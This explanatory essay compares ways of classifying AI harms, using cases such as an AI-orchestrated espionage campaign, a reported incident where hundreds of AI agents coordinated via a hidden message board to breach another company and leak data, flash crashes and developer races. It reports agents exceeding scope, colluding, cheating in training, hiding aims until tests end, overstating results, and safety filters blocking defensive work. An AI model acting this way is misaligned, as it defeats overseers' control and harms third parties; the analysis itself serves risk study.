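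Agents that recognised a test might also wait until it ended to cooperate, just as a single AI system might hide its aims until it was powerful enough to act on them. Finding a bloc in a test is therefore stronger evidence than finding none.

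## What happens to misuse, accidents and structural harm

If a developer's tests reveal a bloc, the right response depends on whether a person is directing the agents, the agents have gone wrong by themselves, or they are reacting to somebody else's agents. The older division into misuse, accidents and structural harm separates these cases. Anyone who wants to classify risks by bloc instead has to show that the new classification can also separate them, or that separating them is unnecessary.

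### Translating the categories into blocs

The most promising translation looks at who acts together and whether the AI systems' principals are among them.

| Category | Translation | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | The bloc that does the harm includes people with harmful aims | A fraudster works with a program that makes deepfakes |
| Accident | AI systems depart from their principals' aims | An invoice checker helps the invoice writer to cheat their owner |
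| Structural harm | Separate blocs fail to make an agreement that would prevent the harm | Fishing fleets each take too much because the others will |

Misuse, accidents and structural harm are then distinguished by who cooperates with whom. Misuse occurs when a machine cooperates with the wrong person, an accident when it fails to cooperate with the right person, and structural harm when the parties fail to cooperate with one another.

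The translation works less well for simple mistakes. If a self-driving car mistakes a white lorry for open sky and drives into it, the car has not left any bloc, because it and its passenger had the same goal of getting the passenger home safely. In Shah and colleagues' terms, the translation covers misalignment, where a system knowingly acts against its developer's intent, but not mistakes. A defender of blocs could say that this bloc had a faulty member, but the fault was in the car's vision, not in how the bloc was organised.

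Structural harm causes a different problem, because it does not always result from the parties failing to agree. In one of Critch and Russell's fictional stories, scientists release a free program that predicts facts about people, and employers use it to screen out applicants who are likely to be arrested within a year. Innocent people who resemble past offenders cannot find work, and some turn to theft. The police also use the program, so they watch the unemployed more closely and arrest more of them, which makes the next predictions worse. The people who suffer have nothing to bargain with, and the employers have not failed to reach any agreement they wanted, because each gets the staff it was looking for.

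### Two attacks by groups of agents

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a spying operation that the company detected in mid-September 2025. Anthropic named the hackers GTG-1002 and judged with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored them. The hackers chose about thirty targets, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Groups of Claude agents then did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, and the hackers broke into a handful of the targets.

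People still made the main decisions. For example, they approved the move from studying a target to breaking in, and chose which data to take. In one typical sequence, the agents worked for one to four hours and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results. Anthropic estimates that people intervened at perhaps four to six critical points in each campaign. Even if all thirty campaigns had been completed, people would have made fewer than 200 of these decisions.

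This case fits the translation of misuse, because the bloc included people with harmful aims. The Hugging Face incident also involved a coordinated group of AI agents that broke into other organisations' systems. Someone who recorded only that would classify the two cases together, although they differ in almost everything a court or safety team would ask about.

| | GTG-1002 | Hugging Face incident |
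|---|---|---|
| Who chose the targets? | People | AI agents |
| Who knew that the attack was unauthorised? | The people, while the agents did not know its purpose | The agents, while OpenAI's staff did not know of the attack |
| Major human decisions during the attack | Perhaps four to six per campaign | None |
| First response | Ban accounts, warn the targets, tell the authorities | Stop the test runs, lock away the main model |
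| Later response | Better detection of harmful users | Stronger isolation, more monitoring, stricter alignment requirements |

Wijk and colleagues found that the agents realised their attack on Hugging Face was out of scope and unethical, whereas OpenAI describes the agents' actions as ones "that no human directed". Anyone who labels a harm as intended or unintended therefore has to specify whose intention they mean.

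According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face reported the break-in to law enforcement before it knew who was responsible. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and five days later OpenAI admitted that its models were behind it. Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, then said that he believed OpenAI had "no malicious intent". Before OpenAI's admission, Hugging Face had to contain the intruder whether or not a criminal had sent it. Intent mattered more afterwards, in deciding whether anyone should face charges and how to prevent another attack.

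A safeguard against misuse also hindered the response. Hugging Face's security team wanted to use leading AI models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, but the models' safety filters blocked the work because the records contained attack code. The team instead ran an open-weight model, which anyone can download, on its own computers. OpenAI later gave Hugging Face access to its models without these restrictions. A company has to know who is asking and why before it makes such an exception, and counting blocs does not provide that information.

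The chances for prevention also came at different times. Anthropic could ban the hackers' accounts, but no outside customer was behind the Hugging Face attack. An agent in OpenAI's systems first left a note for others on 12 May, during training, and a team at the company noticed messages between agents later that month. In early July, staff rebuilt the affected system for other reasons and happened to erase the agents' message board. The agents had a new one by 8 July.

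OpenAI also found that attempts at elaborate cheating became more common during one training run, and that the training then reinforced them. The best time to intervene may therefore have been before the attacking group existed, when there would have been no bloc to list.

The GTG-1002 case also shows an ambiguity in the translation. An accident is supposed to mean that AI systems depart from their principals' aims, but the Claude agents had two sets of principals. They served the hackers against the wishes of Anthropic, which had trained them to avoid harm, so the case counts as misuse if the hackers are the principals and as an accident if Anthropic is. The agents also sometimes failed the hackers by overstating their findings and reporting login details that did not work, so people had to check the results. These failures were accidents within a case of misuse, and they helped the victims.

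### A crash without a common plan

In the flash crash of 2010, trading programs from many companies reacted to one another and wiped more than $1 trillion off the US stock market within minutes. Critch and Russell note that people were able to step in afterwards and reverse the damage.

The companies needed a common rule, which somebody else could impose on them. For example, an exchange can pause trading for everyone when prices fall too quickly. It would be odd to say that the companies failed to agree, because they were competitors and regulators would not want them to decide together when to sell.

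A simple model shows how such a crash can happen. Suppose bad news lowers prices by 1 per cent. Each company's program reacts to any fall by selling enough shares to cause a further fall a tenth as large. With *n* companies, each round of selling causes a fall *n*/10 times the size of the previous one. If *n* is less than 10, the total fall in per cent is

1 + *n*/10 + (*n*/10)² + … = 1 / (1 − *n*/10).

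| Companies | Total fall | Total fall if one company stops selling |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.25% | 1.11% |
| 5 | 2% | 1.67% |
| 8 | 5% | 3.33% |
| 9 | 10% | 5% |
| 10 | Continues until somebody intervenes | 10% |

The programs' behaviour is more than correlated, because each responds to how the others have moved the price. Yet they have no common plan, and an investigator would find no bloc to break up. Closing private channels between the companies would not help, since the programs react to prices that everyone can see.

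The model also shows a weakness in the older categories. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's test for structural harm is whether the risk would stay about the same if one agent changed its behaviour. With five companies, one company's withdrawal reduces the fall by only a sixth, so the harm looks structural. With nine, it halves the fall, and with ten, it reduces a collapse to a bad day's fall. An investigator could then reasonably blame the tenth company for an accident, even though it ran the same program as the other nine.

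### A six-week delay in a race

Rivalry between AI developers is a slower kind of structural problem. On 30 November 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive announced a delay to the company's next model and proposed new laws (Amodei, 2026). The company had put off pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge amount of data, by at least six weeks to make the model safer and protect its weights from theft. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reported that no specific incident had prompted the decision.

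*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei, who calls the delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In September, Amodei had warned in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that a commercial "race to the bottom" could make the risks of AI more acute.

Such a race doesn't require anybody to want harm. RogerDearnaley, a commenter on StanislavKrym's post, explains why a cautious company might keep going. Suppose it thinks powerful AI will turn out well with probability 0.8 if it builds it first, but only 0.6 if a rival does. Stopping alone would then make a good outcome less likely.

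Every company can believe that it is the safest. If three companies believe this, at least two of them are wrong, but all three continue. If an agreement to slow down would raise the probability of a good outcome to 0.9 whichever company came first, all three would prefer the agreement. The translation of structural harm describes this sort of case well.

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, estimated that the delay would postpone the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, only 5 to 7 per cent of six weeks (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). Lifland considers this a slight underestimate.

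The estimate that Anthropic's training delay hardly changed the danger is weak evidence of structural harm from rivalry between companies. Anthropic delayed only a training run and continued its other research, which may explain much of the result. Lifland expects a larger effect from another of Anthropic's steps, a 14-day wait before it uses each new model to improve future ones. If this practice continued throughout the period of rapid progress, it would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. What a company delays can therefore matter as much as whether its rivals do the same.

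Blocs are more helpful for discussing the remedy. Amodei thinks a complete pause is neither feasible nor desirable. He wants legislation that would, among other things, make companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successors. Lifland welcomes this but thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so an international agreement would probably be necessary. Both would call the problem structural, but an analyst who lists the blocs can state exactly where they disagree, which is whether rules for American companies would be enough or China would also have to agree.

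One company may also be able to influence the others without any agreement. Amodei says that when recruits choose Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He says that once a few have done so, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. This is a chief executive's account of his own company's success, so it deserves some caution. But if it is right, "failure to agree" is too narrow a description of structural harm, because a change in incentives could solve the problem while the companies remained rivals.

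Intention matters in this case too. Another commenter, Archimedes, wondered whether Anthropic had simply finished one round of pretraining and had other work for its computers. A third, Jacob Young, thought an employee would expose such a trick. Rivals would have little reason to follow Anthropic's example if they thought it had given up nothing by delaying.

### Harm without any bloc

Critch and Russell imagine a bot that persuades someone to spend a lunch break in New York's Central Park, and the person has a pleasant walk. If a million copies of the bot persuade a million people to go at once, the park becomes terribly crowded.

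No person in this example wants to cause harm, and each copy has given its user what would normally be good advice. The copies do not coordinate, so a list of blocs would contain a million blocs with one member each, and it would look the same if every copy had suggested something different. The translation does not cover this case. The case is not obviously an accident in the older sense either, although the developers could have foreseen it.

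Critch and Russell's remedy is for each copy to take account of roughly how many others are running. Suppose the park has room for 50,000 people at lunchtime. If each of the million copies independently recommends it with a probability of 0.05, an average of 50,000 people will go, and the number will almost always be within 700 of that. The copies can do this without a plan or any knowledge of one another's choices.

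The same kind of failure could be much more serious. Anderson describes two ways many agents could turn harmful at about the same time. A harmful idea could spread from one agent to another, or the agents could all come across the same thing where they work, such as in a company's shared code, even if they had never communicated. Anderson thinks such failures are less dangerous than deliberate coordination but that AI companies underestimate them. Evidence that a model has no lasting harmful goal would not rule them out, because the harmful behaviour would arise from the situation.

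Someone who classifies by bloc could bring in the missing cases by widening the definition to include all agents that behave alike. But the definition would then no longer separate agents that are colluding from agents that merely share a fault. A security team needs that distinction because, if a company blocks one route to a harmful goal, colluding agents may look for another, while agents that merely share a fault will not.

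### Mixed groups and changing groups

When people and machines act together, blocs describe the case better than the older categories do. GTG-1002 is misuse because people chose the targets and approved the main steps. If the hackers had made four decisions per campaign, then two, then only one at the start, and left the agents to choose the later targets, the case would gradually resemble an accident, with no obvious point at which it stopped being misuse. A description of the bloc can record who belonged to it at each stage and who was directing whom.

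Looking at blocs can also show how one kind of harm turns into another. In another of Critch and Russell's stories, a free advice bot becomes so popular that more than half of people in their twenties use it regularly. It often tells them to get some distance from whatever is causing them stress. Normally they would soon forget the idea of quitting a job or a course, but now their friends are considering it too, because the bot gave them the same advice. Groups of friends quit together, and unemployment rises. The copies of the bot were only correlated, but their advice led groups of people to act together. The developers missed the danger because they had never tested the bot on groups of friends.

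The Hugging Face incident changed in a similar way. It began as a familiar kind of accident, with separate agents trying to cheat on a test, and became a joint attack once the agents had a message board. It could also have led to misuse, because some agents copied private data from Hugging Face into a public dataset, where a criminal could have found and used it.

Misuse, accidents and structural harm have always overlapped, so adding blocs as a category does not create the overlap. GTG-1002 was misuse by a group of hackers, but if Anthropic is right about their sponsor, it was also part of a rivalry between states. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI delayed some of its most advanced training runs, so an accident at one company affected the race among all the AI companies.

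### Critch and Russell's decision tree

Critch and Russell's taxonomy is meant to capture both unity and intention. It consists of up to five questions about the creators of a harmful technology, and the first "no" determines the type of harm.

| Question | Type of harm if the answer is no |
|---|---|
| Is one unified group primarily accountable for creating the technology? | Diffusion of responsibility |
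| Do the creators expect it to have a major impact on society? | Bigger than expected |
| Do they expect it to pose a substantial risk to society? | Worse than expected |
| Do they intend it to harm anyone? | Wilful indifference |
| Are they mainly acting for a state? | Criminal weaponisation |

If all five answers are yes, the type is state weaponisation.

The tree fills a gap between misuse and accidents. Critch and Russell describe a company whose automated system discovers that it can attract users by causing problems that only the company's products can solve. Some employees object, but the system is profitable and too opaque for an outside auditor to prove anything, so the company keeps using it. The company does not intend to hurt anyone, and the system does what the company rewards it for. "Wilful indifference" describes this better than "misuse" or "accident", and better than noting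 that the company and its system form one bloc.

Critch and Russell classify the flash crash under diffusion of responsibility. Their remedy for harms of this type, which follows directly from the first question, is one or more institutions that can observe how computer systems interact across the world. They want these institutions because there may be no single company responsible for preventing the harm or even able to notice it.

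GTG-1002 is harder to place because the answer depends on who counts as the creator. The hackers built the system that directed the agents, so if they are the creators, the case is state weaponisation. Anthropic built the model, and it expected AI to have a major impact and pose serious risks but did not intend any harm, so treating it as the creator leads to wilful indifference. That label would be unfair to a company that banned the accounts and warned the victims. Critch and Russell probably intend the first reading, since one of their examples of weaponisation is a criminal who converts delivery drones to carry explosives. Even so, their tree puts a developer that foresees a danger and works to reduce it in the same category as one that ignores it.

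The Hugging Face incident raises the same difficulty. If the question is whether OpenAI expected such models to be risky in general, the incident counts as wilful indifference. If the question is whether OpenAI expected a test to endanger another company, the answer is presumably no, and the incident counts as harm that was worse than expected. In either case, the type would be the same for one agent as for 700, because the tree takes into account whether the creators were united, not whether the machines were.

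The order of the questions also hides some intentions. Suppose one of the companies in a flash crash had placed fake orders to push prices down. The programs would still have many separate creators, so an analyst would stop at the first question and never record the manipulation.

### A label with two parts

A simpler way to keep both kinds of information is to record the cause of a harm and the structure of the blocs separately. The cause is misuse, accident, structural harm or a combination of these. The structure covers who acted together, and whether the others reacted to one another or merely behaved alike.

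| Case | Cause | Bloc structure |
|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002 | Misuse | People and AI agents together, with people in charge |
| Hugging Face incident | Accident | About 700 AI agents together, without their principal |
| Flash crash | Structural harm | Many separate companies whose programs reacted to one another |
| Race between AI developers | Structural harm | Several companies, each united, with no binding agreement among them |
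| Crowd in the park | Accident | No bloc, only copies that gave the same advice |

The first part separates GTG-1002 from the Hugging Face incident, whereas counting coordinated groups would put them in the same category. The second part separates the Hugging Face incident from the crowd in the park. Both are accidents, but a company could prevent the crowd by telling each copy how many others there were. Telling OpenAI's agents the same thing might only have encouraged them to look for one another.

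The two parts also help separate the flash crash from the race between developers. Both are structural, but trading programs react within seconds, and an exchange can stop them all at once. The developers are a handful of companies with months to think, and they could negotiate if the law and their governments allowed it.

Neither part is easy to apply. An analyst might add "structural harm" to the Hugging Face incident after finding that competition had rushed OpenAI's tests, or leave it out for lack of evidence. Allowing combinations also increases the number of labels. Three causes can combine in seven ways, so even four kinds of bloc structure would produce 28 labels. That is manageable in a record of individual incidents, but many labels would have few cases or none, so they would be little help in estimating how common each kind of harm is.

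The label should also include a date because the agents that attacked Hugging Face became a coordinated group within days, while the cause stayed the same.

The classification still leaves out responsibility. OpenAI was not a member of the bloc that attacked Hugging Face, but it had launched the agents and reduced their safeguards. Calling the incident an accident doesn't settle whether OpenAI was careless. An analyst could also record who was best placed to prevent the harm. For the Hugging Face incident this would be OpenAI, and for the crowd in the park it would be the bot's developer. For a flash crash it might be the exchange, even though it made none of the harmful trades.

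In some cases there may be no clear actor to name. *No One to Blame* (2026) identifies nine conditions that prevent people from establishing who is accountable for an AI system. Responsibility can be spread across teams within a company, or among a system's provider, deployers and users. AI agents can also start other agents, and each new one adds a link between the harm and any person who could answer for it.
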